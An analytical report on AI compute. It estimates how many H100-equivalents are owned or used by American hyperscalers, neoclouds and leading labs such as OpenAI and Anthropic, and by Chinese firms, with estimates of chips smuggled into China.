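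Amazon is between Google and Microsoft, with Nvidia supplying slightly more than half of its compute. Epoch AI gives Amazon and Google similar shares of Nvidia's sales, so Amazon should have roughly 1.3 million H100e of Nvidia chips, as Google does. That leaves about 1.2 million H100e for Amazon's own chips, Trainium and the older Inferentia. Around 500,000 H100e of the Trainium chips were at a single campus in Indiana, Project Rainier, which Epoch AI says Anthropic uses. Amazon has the largest capex of the five, but its total includes warehouses, so comparing it with the other firms' capex is misleading.

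Meta is the only one of the five without a cloud division, so it has to find its own uses for all its chips. It uses much of its stock to select the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024, Meta aimed to have compute equal to 600,000 Hoppers by the end of that year. If it met that target, its compute nearly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Meta's ownership will also become harder to define, because outside investors will own part of its planned Hyperion data center.

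### Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI

Oracle joined this group late. Its capex was about $7 billion in both 2022 and 2023 and $11 billion in 2024, then tripled to about $35 billion in the year to November 2025. Between November 2023 and January 2025, Oracle leased more data center capacity in the United States than any other company, over 2 gigawatts, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI cites. It then bought about half of its year-end chip holding in the first three quarters of 2025.

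Even at Abilene, Oracle's largest project, other companies own the site and Oracle buys the chips. Oracle doesn't design accelerators either. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* describes it as building clusters from Nvidia and AMD parts and planning an initial deployment of 50,000 AMD MI450 chips starting in the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's position therefore depends heavily on its customers, above all OpenAI, whose reported five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle begins in 2027.

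CoreWeave's planned spending makes the distinction between neoclouds and hyperscalers look rather arbitrary. The company resembles Oracle without the older software business. It expects to double its capacity during 2026, from 850 megawatts to about 1.7 gigawatts, and to spend $30 billion to $35 billion on capex, about as much as Oracle spent in 2025.

xAI reached the table by a different route. Before SpaceX acquired it, it was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. That made xAI a large owner but not an especially large user, since OpenAI rented about three times as much as xAI owned.

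In 2026 xAI also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, Epoch AI reports. Colossus 1 made up over half of the compute xAI owned at the end of 2025. xAI still counts as the owner of the rented compute, but the deal leaves it with much less for its own models unless Colossus 2 grows as planned to around 1.4 million H100e.

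### The chips without a known American owner

The eight named firms add up to 15.8 million H100e, which is the lower total for American ownership. The world total was about 20 million. Official purchases by Chinese companies account for just over 1 million, so a little over 3 million remain. Counting all of them as American would be wrong, because the group is a mixture:

- Neoclouds other than CoreWeave include American firms such as Lambda, but also Nebius, which is Dutch, and Nscale, which is British.
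- "Sovereign AI" is Nvidia's marketing term for projects that governments outside the United States support. Companies own most of them, often local neoclouds. Nvidia says its main customers of this kind are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.
- Some ordinary businesses buy their own chips, for example to keep data private.
- Research institutions own some as well, including the American national laboratories, which bought many of AMD's MI300A chips.
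- Smugglers took an estimated 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips to China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and small Asian clouds.

At least part of the foreign share can be subtracted. Sovereign projects made up 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Oracle's 7–8% corresponded to just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of that year, so 15% corresponded to about 1 million. Subtracting this leaves about 2.2 million H100e that American owners might have, and an upper total of 18 million.

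The true figure is probably in the lower half of the range between 15.8 and 18 million. The upper total includes no deduction for sovereign projects in the last quarter of 2025 or for smuggled chips. Smuggled chips were not deducted because some may have gone through the same Asian clouds as the sovereign projects, so deducting both could subtract the same chips twice. The upper total is also based on the assumption that every other unallocated chip is American. However, neither total accounts for errors in the named firms' holdings, and the interval for Google's TPUs alone is 1.4 million wide.

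Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the unallocated Nvidia chips. But CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If "bigger" refers to compute, those 15 firms have less than 0.85 million H100e between them, and over 2 million must belong to someone else. The owners could be Asian neoclouds, many very small ones, or businesses that don't disclose their hardware.

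Location provides a partial check on the total. American firms own at least 79% of the world's compute by the count above (15.8 ÷ 20), while 72% of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States. The figures cover slightly different periods, but they are consistent if American firms keep at least 7% of the world's compute abroad, which is unsurprising for companies that run clouds on several continents.

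### The hyperscalers' share since 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' combined share of world compute rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. The series starts in 2024 because estimates of Google's TPUs go back only to 2023, and the shares are unstable when the history is too short. It stops at the end of 2025 because the figures for the first quarter of 2026 were not final when Epoch AI did the analysis.

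A short Epoch AI post gives lower shares, saying that the five control "about two-thirds" of the world's compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. It names the same five firms, so the difference comes from a change in the data. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a correction on April 15, 2026 for Oracle's double-counted chips, which reduced the world total by around 5%. Dividing the old shares by 0.95 turns 67.5% into 71% and 60% into 63%, so the correction is enough to explain the difference.

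Epoch AI has also said "over two-thirds", which is true of either version. It separately estimates that the five own around 60% of all *Nvidia* compute. Their share of compute across all chips is higher because the hyperscalers owned every TPU and Trainium chip.

The hyperscalers' share rose eight percentage points while the total stock was growing rapidly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, it grew from about 2.5 million H100e in early 2024 to 20 million at the end of 2025. The hyperscalers' holdings rose from 1.6 million to 14.2 million, so they bought about 12.6 million of the 17.5 million added, or 72%. Nearly all of today's stock was added in those seven quarters, so the hyperscalers' 71% share mostly reflects who bought chips in that period.

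The five hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data center revenue fell to slightly over 50% in the quarter that ended in January 2026, when its other customers led growth. That fall can be consistent with the trend, because one quarter's purchases barely change a cumulative share. Nvidia sold roughly 2.2 million H100e in November and December 2025. If the hyperscalers had bought 58% of that instead of 53%, they would have had another 0.1 million H100e, about half a percentage point of the world's stock.

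There are signs that the shift lasted, which could make it matter more. Under the categories that Nvidia introduced in 2026, hyperscale customers' share of its data center revenue fell from about 69% in the October 2025 quarter to 56% a year later, though the hyperscale category may include companies outside the five. Whether the hyperscalers' share of all compute also fell depends mostly on TPUs.

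### Shipments and spending in 2026

TPU production jumped in 2026. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter, about 65% more than in the second, and that their combined compute doubled to 2 million H100e. That is about half the TPU compute Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

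Compute grew faster than the number of chips because the average TPU improved from about 2.1 H100e to 2.5. That average is more than a TPUv7 provides, so the total must include a newer model. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i that quarter.

Google no longer gets all of the TPUs produced. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Google would start selling TPU systems to outside customers, including Anthropic and Meta. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has set a target of 1 gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI converts this to about 600,000 TPUv7s, or 10% to 20% of the year's TPU production. At 2.3 H100e each, these would equal about 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025.

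Ownership will be less clear where outside investors are involved. CRN reports that Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028, and that the first $35 billion, for Anthropic's gigawatt, closed in June. If the investors legally own the machines and Anthropic controls them, Epoch AI's loose definition would probably count Anthropic as the owner, though a count based on balance sheets might not.

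A rough calculation suggests that the hyperscalers' share of the stock has probably stopped rising, even though their holdings are growing as fast as ever. The world added about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5 times a year. That implies additions of about 7 million per quarter by the middle of 2026, of which TPUs made up 2 million. Suppose hyperscalers took 55% of the other 5 million, in line with their share of Nvidia's sales. The five hyperscalers' share of new compute was then 68% if Google kept every TPU, or 62% if a fifth of the TPUs went to Anthropic. Including Amazon's Trainium would raise both figures, and including Huawei's chips would lower them.

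Their capex grew about 70% in 2025, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that they were planning similar growth for 2026. By June their capex was four times what it had been when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The effect is visible in national statistics. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, calculates that American businesses' investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Klein also notes that the labs are becoming hyperscalers.

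Firms' purchase commitments extend beyond 2026. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) lists Google's as the largest, at $811 billion, or about 40% of the total. These figures cover promised purchases rather than past capex, and the list includes Apple, which is not one of the five. They don't show how many H100e each firm will own, but they suggest that Google intends to stay the largest owner.

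## How much compute do the leading American labs use?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100e of compute, half as much as Microsoft owned, but owned almost no chips itself. Google DeepMind had nearly as much. The table shows Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates for the five American labs it believes had the most compute. The estimates cover all the chips available to a lab for research, training and inference, including idle ones.

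| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | A guessed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | A guessed share of Meta's chips |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Chip counts at its Memphis sites |

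OpenAI and DeepMind are too close to rank. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI even though their intervals overlap, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025. xAI was probably fifth. The estimate for xAI is the most precise because SpaceX has published chip counts for Colossus 1 and 2. Those sites had about 554,000 H100e, and other sites and rented chips added roughly 61,000. A model run in Epoch AI's methodology gives a slightly higher total of 635,000, with a one-in-three chance that some of Colossus 2's next batch of chips was already running.

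Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that its list leaves out Chinese labs because the researchers know the American industry better. The list also leaves out the model developers inside Microsoft and Amazon.

### From OpenAI's electricity to its chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five labs that has published its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

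Those gigawatts could be IT power, which chips, servers and networking draw, or facility power, which also includes cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% chance, since the technology industry usually quotes it. Facility power is 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power. If the figure were facility power and the ratio were 1.7, OpenAI would have had only 1.1 gigawatts of IT power and just over 1 million H100e, which is hard to reconcile with its spending. After small allowances for rounding and error, the model's central figure is 1,950 megawatts of IT power.

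The amount of compute that power supports depends on the mix of chips. With its share of the server and networking, an H100 draws about 1,453 watts. A GB200, from the Blackwell generation, draws 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s or 1,210 H100e if they are GB200s, so OpenAI's total could be from 1.3 million to 2.4 million H100e.

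Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling, after a lag of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. Blackwell sales began only around the end of 2024, so a longer lag means fewer Blackwells and less compute from the same electricity. The central case has about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell:

- Compute: 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e
- Power: (1.48 × 1,453) + 2,090 = 4,240 watts
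- Compute per megawatt: 4.01 ÷ 0.00424 = about 945 H100e
- OpenAI's total: 1,950 × 945 = 1.84 million H100e

The published figure is about 5% lower, at least partly because OpenAI still had some older A100s, which this calculation excludes. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's electrical power grew 9.5-fold and its compute grew about 17-fold, because each new generation of chips did more computation with the same electricity.

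Estimating OpenAI's compute from its spending is a good check on the power-based estimate because it requires no assumptions about power. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the rate of spending at the end of 2025 and divides it by rental prices to get 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. If spending grew steadily, it had reached about $24.5 billion a year by the end of 2025, or $1.70 an hour for each H100e. That is slightly above the $1.30 to $1.60 that SemiAnalysis found for three-year rentals in August 2025, which is plausible for a company with older contracts. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000.

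### A rival's memo about Anthropic

Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it is based on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small and may not have known about all of Anthropic's contracts, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

The conversion to H100e is harder too. Anthropic says it trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. The Nvidia chips and TPUs average about 977 H100e per megawatt, but Trainium2 provides only about 754. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 accounted for 52% of Anthropic's power:

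- Compute per megawatt: (0.52 × 754) + (0.48 × 977) = 861 H100e
- Anthropic's total: 1,377 × 861 = 1.19 million H100e

The estimate depends far more on the uncertain power figure than on the Trainium share. Raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.30 million to 1.11 million. Raising the power from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts increases it from 0.86 million to 1.64 million.

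Amazon's Project Rainier provides evidence for the Trainium share. Its Indiana campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e, and a Mississippi site with about 200,000 H100e probably also serves Anthropic. Together, the two sites suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium. A total below 500,000 H100e is therefore very unlikely, but this evidence doesn't show how many other chips Anthropic rented.

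Anthropic's spending suggests it has less compute than the memo estimates. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's bill, whereas the memo estimates its power at 74% of OpenAI's. If spending grew steadily from $2.5 billion in 2024, it would have reached an annual rate of about $10.8 billion by the end of 2025. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 0.72 million H100e, which is below the published interval.

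To have 1.19 million, Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.03 an hour for each. It may have paid that little, since Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's chips. Its spending may also have jumped late in the year. Still, the number is probably in the lower half of the interval.

This disagreement also makes Anthropic's growth hard to measure. The estimate for the end of 2024, 209,000 H100e, is based on spending because no power figure exists for that date. The apparent 5.7-fold increase in 2025 may therefore be partly due to the change in method.

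### The labs inside Google and Meta

Epoch AI calculates compute for DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs by starting with each parent company's chips, subtracting those not yet installed, and estimating how much of the rest the lab gets.

| Step | Google DeepMind | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's chips (million H100e) | 4.98 | 2.31 |
| Share in operation | 69% | 74% |
| Chips in operation (million H100e) | 3.42 | 1.72 |
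| Lab's share of those | 46% (32–67%) | 52% (33–81%) |
| Lab's part (million H100e) | 1.58 | 0.89 |
| Rented from other firms (million H100e) | none counted | 0.09 |
| Total (million H100e) | 1.58 | 1.00 |

Each entry is the median of its own set of simulations, so the columns don't add and multiply exactly.

Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. That half includes chips rented to outsiders such as Anthropic, as well as most of the compute that runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half, reasoning that Google probably sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI did. It estimates DeepMind's share of the internal half, which also runs advertising, search, maps and self-driving cars, at 57%. The average of the two shares is the 46% in the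 table.

The 57% figure is mostly judgment. One piece of evidence is that Google's parent, Alphabet, reported $16.76 billion in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", which consist mainly of shared AI research. For comparison, OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development, including about $8 billion on compute. DeepMind's TPUs cost much less than rented Nvidia chips, so it could have had about 1 million H100e for research alone.

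SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training took roughly 40% of all Google's compute. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement. If half of the compute served Cloud, only 10% would be left for consumer Gemini and everything else Google runs internally.

The order of the top two also depends on how quickly Google installs chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI assumed a lag of one quarter and put Google's running fleet at about 4 million H100e instead of 3.42 million. DeepMind's 46% share would then be 1.8 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI's total.

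Meta has disclosed even less. It said early in 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its "core business", which includes the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. But that category also covers spending unrelated to AI, so it doesn't show the lab's share of the chips. Later that year Meta hired aggressively for the lab and promised it "industry-leading levels of compute". Industry commentators guessed at the time that recommendations used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs, while SemiAnalysis estimated that the lab got about half of the compute Meta added in 2025. An estimate of 52% is consistent with both.

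Meta also signed large deals to rent chips from CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius, but most of that capacity had probably not arrived by December 2025. According to CoreWeave's accounts, only two customers each made up more than 10% of its $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the eventual rate.

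### Counting Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic

Adding Microsoft's 3.5 million H100e to OpenAI's 1.74 million gives 5.2 million, but this total double-counts every chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft, because Microsoft's figure includes the chips it owns and OpenAI's includes the chips it uses.

Outsiders can't subtract the overlap exactly, because OpenAI also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave. Oracle's Abilene campus had about 250,000 H100e for OpenAI by September 2025, so OpenAI can't have had much more than 1.5 million from Microsoft. Three companies may have a claim to some chips. A customer that Epoch AI identifies as Microsoft provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. If Microsoft used some of that capacity to serve OpenAI, CoreWeave owned the chips, Microsoft rented them and OpenAI ran its models on them.

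The overlap between Amazon and Anthropic is a little clearer, since Amazon owned every Trainium chip. Anthropic's 52% share of power works out to about 0.54 million H100e of Trainium2, over a fifth of Amazon's 2.5 million. Anthropic's remaining 0.65 million or so is Nvidia chips and TPUs from Amazon and Google, in unknown proportions.

Both labs now have more suppliers. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic still called Amazon's cloud division its primary cloud provider and training partner when it announced its Series H fundraising. But its minimum commitments, which Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, takes from the company's amended filing for a stock market listing, are larger for Google:

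| Cloud company | Anthropic's minimum commitment | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | 44% |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 40% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 16% |

Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the companies deliver it.

### Models that run on a partner's cloud

Businesses can also use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure, and Anthropic's through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The chips that run the models for these customers bring the lab revenue, but the lab may not be able to move them to research.

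Epoch AI's estimate of each lab's compute follows that lab's accounting. Until 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from its models that Microsoft hosted, and it didn't pay for the compute, so its total probably excludes the chips that ran them. Anthropic records all of the revenue from its models that other companies host, and it pays for the compute, so its total includes the chips that run them.

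This makes Anthropic's compute look somewhat closer to OpenAI's than it was. Microsoft's chips for OpenAI's models may have been up to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, while partner clouds made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's.

| Treatment of partner clouds | OpenAI (million H100e) | Anthropic (million H100e) | OpenAI ÷ Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.74 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| Leave them out for both | 1.74 | 1.07 | 1.6 |
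| Include them for both | up to 2.18 | 1.19 | up to 1.8 |

The 10% figure is a rough inference. Anthropic reportedly paid its partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of revenue. If they kept 20% to 40% of sales, they sold at least $0.9 billion of Anthropic's services, compared with its total revenue of $4.5 billion. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, so serving a fifth or a quarter of its sales required only about a tenth of its chips.

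In April 2026, OpenAI stopped receiving any share of revenue from models that Microsoft hosts, which weakened the case for counting the chips that run those models as OpenAI's.

### The labs' share of world compute

In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its September figures, which allow a better test, add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million in operation, assuming chips take one quarter to install. If the errors in the five labs' estimates were independent, the total would probably be between 5 and 7.5 million, or at most 47%.

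The installation lag could weaken the claim more. With a lag of two quarters, only about 12 million H100e were running, and 6.1 million would be just over half of that. But a longer lag also lowers the estimates for Google's and Meta's labs, because it reduces how much compute those companies had running.

| Installation lag | World compute in operation (million H100e) | Five labs (million H100e) | Labs' share |
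|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 7.1 | 36% |
| One quarter | 16 | 6.1 | 38% |
| Two quarters | 12 | 5.6 | 47% |

The first and last rows adjust only the figures for DeepMind and Meta's lab. Including Microsoft's chips for OpenAI's models could add 0.4 million and bring the last row to 51%. But a two-quarter lag would also mean that OpenAI had fewer Blackwells, which could reduce its total by about the same amount. The claim therefore holds in every likely case, but only narrowly if installation was slow.

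OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.9 million of the 16 million H100e, or 18%. Much of the compute outside the five labs ran Google's and Meta's other products. Smaller model developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and AI for images, biology and robotics probably accounted for much of the rest.

### Labs as owners and owners as landlords

The labs' spending has risen steeply since then. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in testimony that its compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Less than a third of that went to serving customers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $3.3 billion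 for the first.

Some of Anthropic's new capacity comes from SpaceX, xAI's parent. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that their first deal, in May 2026, covered more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1. Forlini reports that this deal and the others the two companies signed by October give Anthropic access to up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. That is about as much as Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google. But the arrangement may not last, since either company could end the original agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Verdict, a business news site.

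SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, and renting out Colossus 1 left xAI with around 1.1 million at most. Google then agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs, probably equal to 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the August 2025 price for a three-year rental. At such prices, a lab that is behind its competitors can earn more by renting out its compute than by running its own models.

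Anthropic, by contrast, has a program for dedicated data centers, called Anthropic Direct, in which partners will provide the land, power and buildings. Anthropic also buys some of the computing equipment directly, according to the filing quoted by Klein. Forlini puts the rent under the program's five-year leases at $125.2 billion.

Anthropic has bought little compute outright so far. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. At Google's price of about $5,200 per H100e, the whole $482 million would have bought fewer than 100,000 H100e of TPUs.

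Anthropic also leases TPUs that a separate company bought, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that company's debt of about $35 billion, so Broadcom bears much of the risk if Anthropic stops paying.

### Will two labs control most compute by 2028?

In August 2026, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicted in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that the two companies would control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. "Control" here includes rented chips and the chips Amazon uses to serve Anthropic's models to Amazon's customers.

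Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028. He puts the two labs' share of the additions at about 30% in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027, and in the forecast it reaches 70% to 80% in 2028. The table uses the middle of each range. It starts from 3.3 gigawatts for the two labs and about 20 for the world, roughly what 20 million H100e would draw.

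| End of year | World total (GW) | Two labs' share of the year's additions | Two labs' total (GW) | Two labs' share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | – | 3.3 | 17% |
| 2026 | 50 | 30% | 12 | 25% |
| 2027 | 100 | 45% | 35 | 35% |
| 2028 | 170 | 75% | 87 | 51% |

The labs' share of compute is barely half when measured in electricity. Patel also agreed with his interviewer that the world total would exceed 200 gigawatts, which would reduce the labs' share to 44%.

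His argument therefore relies on newer chips being more efficient per watt, since the labs would have a disproportionate share of them. He says current chips are three to five times as efficient as the previous generation. The gain in peak 8-bit arithmetic from an H100 to a GB200 is smaller, about 1.8 times. But even if efficiency improves by only a third each year, roughly the pace of OpenAI's fleet, the labs would have 57% of the world's compute in 2028.

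Whether the labs end up with a majority of compute depends almost entirely on 2028. If they took 45% of that year's additions, as forecast for 2027, they would have about 41% of compute at the end of the year. For a majority, they would need a little over 60% of the additions. The 2027 forecast is much more certain, because Patel bases it on contracts that the labs have already signed.

To get 70% of the world's compute, the labs would have to outbid everyone else. Patel says most compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, and that almost anyone can make money at that price by running a freely available model such as Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, so it can afford to pay more. Patel thinks the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get that 70%. But he expects most compute to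 sell for less than $20 million at the end of 2027, so prices would have to rise very quickly in 2028. Even at those higher prices, he isn't sure that Google, Meta or Amazon would sell so much of their capacity.

The labs' revenue advantage also depends on whether they are allowed and willing to sell their best models. When Patel spoke, both labs were holding back models over safety, and OpenAI had paused training for two weeks. If regulation or caution keeps the best models off the market, he argues, competitors will catch up with the models the labs sell, and the labs will lose their reason to pay more for chips. He also mentions restrictions on data centers in New York and Texas, which would reduce supply and raise costs.

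Financing could also limit compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The November amendment to Anthropic's filing shows that this conclusion depends heavily on revenue growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the company's obligations fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, an annual rate of $46 billion, so it would have to grow by about half to cover them. It has been growing much faster than that. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic can't easily get out of its commitments, while its customers can leave at any time.

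## How much AI compute do Chinese firms own in total?

Chinese firms owned roughly 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about a tenth of the world's stock and less than half of what Google owned. The true figure could plausibly be from 1.5 million to 3 million, mainly because nobody knows how many chips smugglers brought in. These figures exclude the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

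The total covers every AI chip in mainland China that analysts can count, including chips owned by technology companies, state-backed data centers, telecom operators and universities. A firm's share is therefore its share of all Chinese-owned compute.

### Legal imports and domestic chips

ChinaTalk's 2026 count adds up the chips that foreign companies sold to China legally, chips that smugglers brought in, and chips that Chinese companies designed. The legal imports are the most certain part, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

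| Chip | Legal sales to China ended | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | various | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| Total | | 1,966,000 | 463,000 |

Each row follows a change in American export rules. After the United States restricted the A100 in October 2022, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but almost the same arithmetic performance. A year later the United States restricted those too, and Nvidia turned to the much weaker H20. The H800s are 6% of the legal chips but a quarter of the legal compute. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for all the legal compute is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, and most of the uncertainty is about how many A100s went to China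 before Nvidia made separate models for the Chinese market.

Chinese designers supplied about twice as much compute as the legal imports:

| Designer | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Ascend 910C) | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Huawei (Ascend 910B) | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
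| Five smaller designers | 195,000 | 36,700 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | 904,000 |

More than half of the domestic compute comes from one chip, the 910C, so an error in its estimated performance would noticeably change the total. ChinaTalk gives a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, partly because it is unclear how to convert Huawei's chips to H100e. It also doubts that Chinese chips perform as well as their makers advertise. The count is a little too low because some of the smaller designers' figures stop in June 2025, but it also includes chips that have since worn out.

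### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

ChinaTalk estimates smuggled compute at 452,000 H100e, with a range of 194,000 to 1.35 million. Of this, 140,000 is for 2024 and comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS counted chips, and ChinaTalk treats each chip as one H100e. About a third of the chips were probably older A100s, which would reduce the 2024 figure to about 103,000.

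The 2025 part, 312,000, comes from a simulation that is sensitive to news. Its median was 240,000 until American prosecutors accused Supermicro executives of scheming to divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) arrives at a higher figure, 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. One starts from known cases of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for most of that: the Supermicro servers (141,000) and chips imported by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, that Nvidia's auditors couldn't find (111,000). The model then allows for chips that never reached China, for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody detected. Rough midpoints for these adjustments give a similar answer:

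- Chips that reached China, counting three-quarters of the Supermicro case, half of the Megaspeed case and all of the others: 191,000 H100e
- After a 20% discount for false or exaggerated reports: 153,000
- If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling: 153,000 ÷ 0.25 = 610,000

The simulation's median for this method is 530,000. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, for which the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI bases the rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and varies it from 10% to 80%.

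The other method estimates the size of the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Journalists found dozens of vendors in 2024. If about 75 vendors each sold about 1,560 chips a year, and 82% of smuggled chips went through such vendors, the total for that year was 75 × 1,560 ÷ 0.82, or about 143,000 chips. Over both years, this method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100e. The two results are reasonably close, but both rely heavily on press investigations and may include some of the same chips.

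Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mostly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved better chips. It assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which fits reports that the Blackwell B200 was the most sought-after model on the Chinese market.

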